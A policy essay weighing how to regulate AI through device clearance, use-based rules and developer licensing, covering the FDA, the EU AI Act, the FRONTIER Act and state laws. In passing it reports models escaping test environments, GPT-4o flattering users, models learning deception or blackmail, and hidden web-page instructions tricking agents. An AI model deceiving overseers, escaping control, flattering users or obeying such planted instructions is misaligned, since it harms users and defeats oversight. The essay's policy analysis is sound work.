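Most AI medical devices go through 510(k) clearance. The applicant names a similar device already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the applicant must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, after which it can serve as a predicate for others. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials and a factory inspection.

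The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 went through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. More than three-quarters are for radiology, where a typical product might flag a possible bleed on a brain scan.

Clearance by comparison has much the same weakness as the amended certificates that Boeing relied on for the 737 MAX. A device can be cleared as equivalent to one that was itself cleared as equivalent to an older one, and small differences can add up along the chain. The evidence behind each device can also be thin. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. It could link only 34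 of them to registered prospective trials, and three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

Software that measures a tumor can be useful without a trial showing that it saves lives, so those numbers are not as bad as they look. But a hospital that buys a cleared device may assume that someone has shown it helps patients, when clearance usually means only that it does a stated task about as well as an earlier product.

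Very few of these devices use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Mesko counts none. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes one, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol operates behind it and clinicians supervise. The two counts may differ because the FDA's list did not separately identify devices with language models when the agency asked companies to mention them in their public summaries.

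#### Preapproved changes

A company generally needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with each new batch of data, this could mean a new application every few months. In 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA had accepted the earliest of these plans by 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

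The company submits the plan with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release the covered updates without a new marketing application for each, according to a summary on Mondaq.

The startup's plan might allow it to retrain the dosing component every three months on records from new hospitals. It would have to test each version on the same 2,000 held-back cases, including 300 patients with kidney failure, and could release the version only if unsafe suggestions stayed below a set rate in both groups. If a version failed, the startup would have to keep the old one. Extending the component to children would require a new application because it would change the intended use.

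This arrangement fixes one of the problems investigators found at Boeing. The regulator decides which changes are acceptable before the company builds them, so the company can't get a lighter review later by describing a large change as a small one. But the plan still depends on good tests. If the startup and the FDA both forgot kidney patients when they agreed on the plan, every later version could pass without being checked for them.

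#### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments for two months. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and takes no position on whether existing law would allow its ideas. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), but Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away.

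The FDA would grade each function of a device on how far it goes beyond giving information, up to acting without supervision, and on how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. In the agency's examples, as cited by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy gets a low grade and advising a patient how to adjust insulin gets a high one, although both only give information. Adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade.

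The FDA accepts that the possible inputs and outputs of a generative AI device may be too numerous to test in the usual way. It is therefore considering an approach inspired by how clinicians are examined and licensed, since they also can't practice on every possible case before they qualify. The company would test the device on a set of competencies and then confirm the results in realistic conditions. According to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", with its instructions and filters, instead of the underlying model alone.

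One of the ten proposed competencies covers calculations, including doses adjusted for a patient's weight and kidney function. An examiner using that list would very likely have caught the startup's error. For confirmation, the startup could use shadow deployment, in which the assistant runs on real patients' records but the nurses never see its suggestions. Specialists could compare those suggestions with what the patients received.

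Someone still has to decide what counts as a passing score. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should come from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA does not discuss how a company should write those requirements for a product whose answers vary.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this, partly because studies before approval can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, though Innolitics sells its services to such companies. Lenz notes that the FDA has proposed the same trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

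That reluctance seems justified for errors that hurt people quickly. Suppose 100 hospitals use the triage assistant, each with 50,000 emergency patients a year, 2% of whom have kidney failure. If the assistant suggests a dose for every patient, the faulty system would advise on about 1,900 kidney patients a week. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of the suggestions would see about 19 of these cases in the first week. They would probably notice the pattern, but only after the assistant had given bad advice on many patients. A few hundred test cases before approval would have found the same problem without exposing any patients to it.

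### What off-label use shows

Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. But off-label prescribing helps many patients, especially children, because companies often test drugs only on adults.

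In the 1990s, doctors widely prescribed the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and phentermine together. The FDA had approved each drug but never the combination. In 1997, doctors reported damaged heart valves in patients who took both, and fenfluramine's manufacturer withdrew it that year. Reviewing each drug separately had not established whether they were safe to take together.

Approval for an intended use therefore restricts the seller much more than the user. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle a case that was largely about promoting drugs for unapproved uses, but doctors were generally free to prescribe the drugs for those uses. Similarly, a nurse might ask the triage assistant about a six-year-old even if its certificate doesn't cover children.

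Unlike a pill, software can refuse to be used outside its approved purpose. The assistant could read the child's age in the record and decline to suggest a dose. Another competency the FDA has proposed is staying within scope, even when a user tries to trick the device or a long conversation drifts. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. An examiner of deployment contexts should test these limits as carefully as the main function, since they keep the system within the use that the certificate describes.

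### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea across the economy. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. The second is to have an intended purpose on a list that covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

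The act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The company has to document why the exemption applies, and it can't use it for a system that profiles people.

| Use | Who assesses the system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise an outside assessor | December 2, 2027 |
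| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exam grading and credit scoring | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The assessor that the product's own safety law requires | August 2, 2028 |

The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. For most listed uses, it assesses its own system. It must manage risks, check its data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. This is not a license by the usual definition, because nobody outside the company has to approve the system first, although authorities can order a bad system off the market later.

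The triage assistant would be high-risk on both grounds, because emergency triage is on the list and software that suggests doses is normally a medical device. An outside assessor would have to examine it under the medical device rules, which already apply, but a company that sold software for rejecting job applicants could approve its own product.

The dates come from an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment delayed the rules for the listed uses, which were due to apply that August, by 16 months and the rules for products by a year. Systems already on the market by the new dates can generally stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to release systems early and then change them little.

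Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real, because the EU delayed the requirements for high-risk systems without reducing them. The EU has the broadest use-based regime on paper, but because of the delay its central rules have not yet applied to any company, so there are no results to evaluate.

### The case for regulating uses

The main alternative to model licensing is to regulate how AI is used, as the IEEE Spectrum essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* proposes. Supporters point out that harm depends on context, so a system that sets drug doses needs an examiner and one that writes birthday poems does not. An essay in Tech Policy Press about the EU's rules argued that even a developer that designs its model well can't guarantee that the model is safe in every product, or decide whether a particular product should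 exist.

The venture capital firm a16z adds that people who break the law are liable whatever tool they use, and that lawmakers don't create separate rules for making hammers. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has a stake in keeping development unregulated. Its analogy also depends on the tool. The federal government does license the manufacture of explosives, because punishing people after they misuse them would be too late.

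A better argument is that use-based rules let officials ask questions they know how to answer. Emergency doctors can agree on what a safe dose is, but it is unclear what "safe" means for a model that can do almost anything.

#### Regulators that already exist

Federal agencies already oversee most of the settings where AI could hurt people. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues argue in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024) that relying on these agencies is the most effective strategy, at least in the near term. A new AI agency would take years to fund and staff, and they think it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation and every other industry.

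A case study of the FAA tested the idea on air traffic control and systems aboard aircraft. It found that the agency's legal powers generally cover AI in both, but that there were gaps in the rules and procedures the FAA had written under those powers, including those for software assurance, testing, pilot licensing and cybersecurity. Two problems seemed likely to recur at other agencies: a shortage of staff who understand AI and a lack of tests that show whether a system is safe in a given setting.

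The FAA is a favorable case because Congress gave it unusually broad power to approve things in advance. Many agencies can act only after someone gets hurt, and they may not know what powers they have. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to review their authority over private uses of AI, and the health department was one of the few that responded, according to Corrigan and colleagues.

Courts have also become less willing to let agencies stretch old laws. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Lenz thinks even the FDA may need new authority to carry out its ideas for monitoring generative AI after sale, though its ideas for reviewing it before sale fit existing processes.

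### Where approval of uses falls short

#### No complete list of uses

A witness told Canadian legislators that no one can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT (openparliament.ca). An essay in Fortune (2026) similarly argues against testing before deployment, because regulators can't anticipate every context in which a system will operate or every tool it might use. It proposes evaluating systems continuously in real use instead.

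The objection does little to weaken the FDA's approach, because a company that wants to sell a medical product has to state the product's intended use, and the examiner can ignore other uses.

Uses are harder to approve when no company declares them. Someone with chest pain can describe it to a general chatbot whose maker has never claimed a medical purpose, and get advice similar to the triage assistant's. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not settle when a function like this counts as a device. If only a company's claims decide, a chatbot with a disclaimer will avoid the review that a more careful company faces when it applies for approval.

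The FDA could consider how a product behaves as well as what its developer claims. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider a product's realistic outputs along with its stated purpose when judging whether it is a device. A workable rule might cover any product that regularly gives individual treatment advice. The developer could then seek approval or make the product stop giving such advice. Stopping would, however, take advice away from the many people who use chatbots because they can't easily see a doctor. Corrigan and colleagues concede that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency and that Congress may need to create new powers to regulate them.

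#### Burdens on the companies that use AI

Many more companies use AI than build it, so use-based rules can reach much further than model rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. They argue that this definition was so broad that an employer might have had to write an assessment for posting a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post. Their example is a small business, but by their own description the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, so a company with a few thousand employees would be a fairer example.

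Their criticism is sound for that bill, but the burden depends on who must hold the certificate. Under the Texas bill, every large company that used a hiring tool would have had to do its own paperwork, often on technical questions it couldn't answer. The FDA puts most of the work on the manufacturer, and one clearance covers every hospital that buys the device. The startup would test the triage assistant on kidney patients once, even if 500 hospitals bought it.

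Hospitals would keep fewer duties, such as training nurses and reporting accidents. They should also run a short local check, because a system that works in one hospital may make errors on another's records. The law can limit the burden further by covering final decisions with serious consequences but not the minor steps that lead to them.

#### People who never apply

The thief in the invented case would not apply for approval to use the stolen model, and neither would anyone who wanted a model to help make a weapon. Laws against the harmful act would still apply, but punishment may deter few people who are willing to cause mass deaths. Some controls on materials would make an attack harder. A terrorist who learned how to grow a dangerous pathogen would still need a sample, and the government licenses laboratories that hold such pathogens. But a cyberattack requires nothing that a regulator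 could withhold.

Some dangers also arise before any use is approved. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model that learns to deceive people will probably learn this in training, and that the businesses using it will have little ability to notice. It would make little sense to hold users responsible for preventing a model from blackmailing them. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments in 2026 before any customer had deployed them. Approving uses can protect patients, borrowers and job applicants from bad products, but it doesn't adequately address these dangers and can't substitute for controls on the developer.

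### When the underlying model changes

Suppose the startup's assistant wins approval, and a year later the developer retires the underlying model and offers a newer one. The new model may be better at almost everything and still handle doses differently. The startup holds the approval, so it has to show that the assistant is still safe. Under the approach in the FDA's paper, too, the company behind a device would remain responsible for the finished product even when another company supplies the model.

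The company would repeat the competency tests from its original application and compare the results. It is less clear when the FDA would have to look at them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possibilities ranging from an entry in the company's own quality records to advance authorization. A change plan could cover small updates, but a completely new model would be hard to describe in a plan written a year earlier, so the FDA should normally review the results before the startup switches.

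In the EU, a provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system keeps learning and the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), an organization that substantially modifies a system, or turns it to a high-risk use, takes on the provider's obligations. A hospital can therefore take on these duties by accident. If its own engineers connected the assistant to a different model, the hospital would probably have to do the new assessment.

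None of this works if the startup doesn't know that the model has changed. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it overnight. Innolitics recommends that companies negotiate contracts that fix the model's version and require notice of changes, but a startup with one product may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract from a frontier developer. Innolitics also proposed to the FDA that a company could rerun a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes.

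The FDA has suggested extending master files to AI. A developer could give the agency confidential details of a model's training data, known failures and update commitments, and device companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission. If 50 companies built products on the same model, the FDA would not have to ask each one how the developer trained it. The file would not authorize the model for any use, so each company would still have to test its own product. Filing would also be voluntary, and developers have little reason to disclose much for the sake of a few medical customers.

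A licensing law could make some of this compulsory. It could require any developer that sells a model for use in approved products to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running long enough for customers to retest, perhaps six months. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, because an old version with a known flaw may be more dangerous than a new one that nobody has tested on doses. After such a fix, the startup could switch off the dosing feature and leave the triage ranking on while it repeated the tests for both.

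## Licensing the developer

Many of the safeguards above depend on how a company behaves. Its staff have to guard the weights, respond to alarms at any hour and warn the triage startup before retiring a model. A developer license would let a company build frontier models only if it does these things reliably, and one license would cover every model it makes.

The applicant would explain how it decides to train and release models, who can overrule those decisions, how it vets employees and what it does after an accident. It would also hand over records that show whether it follows its own rules. The examiner would read the records, interview staff and run drills. The license would certify that the company can find and control the dangers of its own work, but not that any particular model is safe. Congress created a certificate like this for aircraft designers and later repealed it. Support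 for regulating AI at the company level is growing.

### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for what they call entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of characteristics such as its research spending. Their argument has five premises.

One argument for licensing developers is that some risks do not come from a model's features. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that watches for saboteurs. Testing the company's models would not reveal these problems.

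Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that information but can do little with it. Each might pass its own examination, but the danger depends on whether the company lets them work together.

Their third premise is that a developer has to keep working to make a model safe, because people keep inventing new attacks. For example, an attacker might hide instructions on a web page to trick an AI agent that reads it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next. So American regulators approve drugs one product at a time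 but supervise banks largely as companies.

The fourth premise is that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce this uncertainty. If the law covered a developer only when one of its models showed a dangerous tendency, the developer would have a reason not to look for such tendencies. Covering developers based on their size weakens this incentive.

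Frontier AI companies change more slowly than their models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such firms in the United States. Legislators can also follow a company's budget more easily than changes in training methods.

They conclude that a company's characteristics should decide whether the law applies, and that the company's duties should cover its risky activities as a whole. One benefit is that the law would not have to define a "new" model. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models. It would also disclose any decision likely to greatly increase ability or risk, whether it called that decision a release, an update or a new way of training.

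This solves less than it seems to, because someone, usually the company, would still have to judge what counts as a large jump. The premises about stolen methods and sabotage are stronger, since no test of a finished model can find those problems. They are good reasons to inspect developers, but they don't show that inspecting models is unnecessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim otherwise, and they call their ideas exploratory.

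They also leave open how strict the rules should be. A company might only have to publish information, or it might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The only option that would amount to a license is regulating the company like a nuclear plant, with operating licenses and constant inspections.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending brings in a well-funded newcomer before it finishes its first model. A company could try to stay under the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already deal with this by looking at who controls a group of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because there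 are so few developers at the frontier.

A harder case is a capable company that really does spend less. At roughly $140 million for a run of 10^26 operations, a newcomer could pay for several in a year and stay below the trigger if it kept its other costs down. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at under $6 million, although that figure left out research and earlier experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

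Banking also shows what can go wrong with a size threshold. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022. The following March, its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day and the bank failed. The government protected all the bank's deposits because it feared the panic would spread. Supervisors had identified the bank's weaknesses, but 31 of their warnings were still unresolved when it collapsed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

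### Where a company license could fail

A well-run company can still release a bad model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it so eager to please that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had followed its usual review, in which the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days. An examiner of the company might have approved of nearly every step, but asking the model a few hundred personal questions would probably have revealed the problem.

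Revoking a company's license is also much harder than withdrawing one product. If the government revoked the developer's license over the theft in the invented case, it could also shut off the triage assistant and every other product built on the developer's models. Officials who know this will hesitate to revoke the license, and the company will expect them to hesitate.

Prosecutors faced this problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then tens of thousands of employees had lost their jobs. The collapse left large companies with four big auditors to choose from. When one of those four, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors let it avoid a trial in return for a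 large payment and outside monitoring.

A licensing regulator needs penalties harsher than a fine but milder than closure. The Federal Reserve imposed one on Wells Fargo in 2018, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 but let it keep serving customers, and the limit lasted until 2025. An AI regulator could forbid a developer to start another large training run until it fixed its security, while customers such as hospitals kept using its existing models.

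### The FDA's trial of company certification

The FDA has tried certifying companies instead of individual products. Its Software Precertification pilot began in 2017 and covered software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that treats insomnia. The agency thought its usual review, which Congress had designed for hardware, was poorly suited to products that companies update every few weeks.

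The FDA planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". A precertified company could then sell its lowest-risk software without a review of each product and get a quicker review for riskier software. In return, it would give the agency data on how its products performed in real use.

More than 100 companies showed interest, and the FDA chose nine. They included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, as well as small firms and Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes software for people with diabetes. The agency tested whether appraising a company could replace part of a product review by trying both on the same product. Pear Therapeutics' insomnia program, for example, went through ordinary 510(k) clearance and the pilot's review at the same time.

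The pilot ended in September 2022, and the FDA never put the full program into operation. In its final report, the agency mostly blamed its limited legal powers. It had used the De Novo route for novel devices, but any company can use a device authorized that way as a predicate. The FDA therefore could not reserve the easier treatment for companies it had appraised. It also could not make the nine companies hand over information that existing law did not require. The pilot had few suitable products, which left little evidence for judging the idea. The FDA concluded that a new approach would need an act of Congress.

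The pilot therefore showed that an agency can't easily improvise a company license under a law about products. It did not settle the more important question of whether companies with good procedures reliably make safe software. Three Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had raised other doubts in 2018 about the agency's legal authority and how it would judge excellence. A company can also change while its certificate is still in force. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and dismissed most of its staff, so an appraisal of its team from the year before would have been of little use by then.

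### Laboratories and the tests they invent

The United States already licenses medical laboratories as organizations. Under a 1988 law, a laboratory can't test patients without a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which can revoke it. CMS inspectors check the staff's qualifications, the equipment and the quality control, usually every two years. For many kinds of test, the laboratory must also analyze samples from an outside body that knows the correct results.

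CMS checks whether a laboratory measures accurately, but not whether the measurement is medically useful. A laboratory could measure a protein perfectly and sell the result as a test for a cancer that the protein does not predict. The FDA examines medical usefulness when a manufacturer sells a test kit, but for decades it chose not to enforce most of its rules on laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself.

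Certifying the laboratory of the blood-testing startup Theranos gave the government a way to close it, but only after patients had relied on its results. Theranos held a CMS certificate while it sold unreliable tests. After a former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to CMS in 2015, inspectors found problems serious enough to endanger patients. The agency moved to revoke the certificate the next year, and Theranos threw out two years of results from its own testing machine.

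In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have brought laboratory-developed tests under its device regulations over four years. Laboratories sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, holding that these tests are professional services rather than devices and that Congress had given oversight of laboratories to CMS. He relied partly on *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision against deferring to agencies. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

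AI developers could make the same argument. If Congress licensed only the company and an agency later tried to examine its models, the company could say that Congress had chosen licensing instead of model examination. A licensing law should therefore state that a company's license does not replace examination of its models.

Congress has considered a compromise for laboratories, the VALID Act. The bill would have let the FDA review one representative test along with the laboratory's methods, then allow the laboratory to sell similar tests without separate reviews. Lawmakers left it out of a spending package in December 2022. The same arrangement might suit a developer that releases a family of closely related models.

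### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed company-based bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It has three sponsors from each party and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of it. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

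| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report on the risks of internal use |
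| Very large frontier developer | Had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verification organization |

The money tests count a company together with its affiliates, so it is harder for a company to avoid them by splitting up. But a company must meet the computing test before its revenue or spending matters, so the bill keeps the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. The duties also apply mainly to models above 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that, so Anthropic would not have to publish the bill's safety report on them, even if another model put it in the top tier.

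The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to models that fell below the thresholds as training became more efficient.

#### A registry without a gatekeeper

Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies only the company, its offices, its main owners and the people to contact. The developer renews it each year and pays a fee, and the Under Secretary publishes a list of developers that have filed. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no ground to reject a complete and truthful statement. A developer that ignores the requirement faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small relative to a large developer's budget.

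#### Two kinds of outside check

The yearly audit compares what a large developer did with what it promised in its own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. A developer could get a clean report by keeping weak promises.

For very large developers, an independent verification organization would also judge whether the framework and the company's controls are good enough. The organization could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would act on any recommendations, and the organization would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response. If new information undermined an earlier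 favorable finding, the organization would have to report that within seven days.

Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank FAI, calls the bill the most promising so far, partly because it licenses these organizations instead of writing technical standards into law. The approach is flexible, but its standard is weak. A developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths. The developer could argue that it will speed up medical research enough to save far more than 100 lives. Almost any useful model would pass under that reasoning.

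The bill licenses only verification organizations. The Under Secretary could refuse a license to an applicant that was not independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if models that the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the organization had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. The threat of revocation matters because the developer hires its own verifier and would otherwise be tempted to pick a lenient one. The bill also makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing the license would be the main penalty they faced.

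An unfavorable report would not by itself stop a release. The bill requires the developer to respond to the report and leaves the Under Secretary to decide, by regulation, when a developer must fix a problem.

#### Incidents and emergency orders

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The definition covers theft of weights, loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. In the invented case, the developer would have to report the theft once it found out. The dosing error would not count, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in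 damage, involving weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or models that evade control.

The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one still in training or used only inside the company. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order and decide the matter within another 30. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

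An order would normally also cover fine-tuned and compressed copies of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. This avoids many of the arguments about whether a changed model is a new one. But except on constitutional grounds, developers could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

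The bill would also protect developers by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration is already holding back models informally for that reason, developers could ask a court to stop it.

#### What states would lose

States could no longer place new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risks. Lori Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* that this restriction targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

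In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects to this loss of state power and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence, and employees could presumably do the same. But it does not protect them from retaliation, and the channel does not cover violations that cause no incident, such as a manager quietly skipping a required test. This is a serious omission from a law about how companies behave, since the Theranos case began to unravel partly because a former employee wrote to the regulator.

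### State laws and OpenAI's blueprint

The three state laws already regulate the company more than the model. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois passed a similar law that goes further by requiring independent audits, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

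| Law or proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Could the government refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; for most duties, also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | No |
| New York RAISE Act | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for large frontier developers | Registration, published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
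| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Computing, then revenue and spending | Framework, audits, incident reports and, for the largest, outside verification | Only to verifiers; it could also halt a model in an emergency |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models, and large developers | Government test before release, yearly audits, incident reports | No |

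New York's legislature originally chose a trigger closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The bill it passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that replaced this spending test with a revenue test like California's.

A revenue test misses a well-funded company with no customers. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that would escape the duties of a large developer under California law, New York law and the FRONTIER Act, however much it spent on training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it once it planned to spend $1 billion in a year.

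OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on June 2, 2026, would turn the provisions that the state laws share into federal law and then block states from regulating the same risks. Unlike the state laws, it would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before public release. That requirement would begin only once the office had enough staff and expertise.

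CAISI could recommend safeguards after its evaluation, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments", so the evaluation would not be a license. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. This proposal is a considerable retreat from OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023.

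The blueprint concerns the company more than that test suggests. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds. They would look at security, monitoring, models in internal use, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI, which would itself have to admit the assessors, argues that tests before release may not show governments how these things change over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan make much the same case for looking at the whole company.

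None of these laws and proposals would license a developer. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because it already includes a registry and an outside assessment of each of the largest companies. Congress could turn it into a developer license by letting the Under Secretary refuse or suspend a company's registration when a verifier found its controls inadequate.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers have begun to let outsiders observe their work before any law requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports.

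OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

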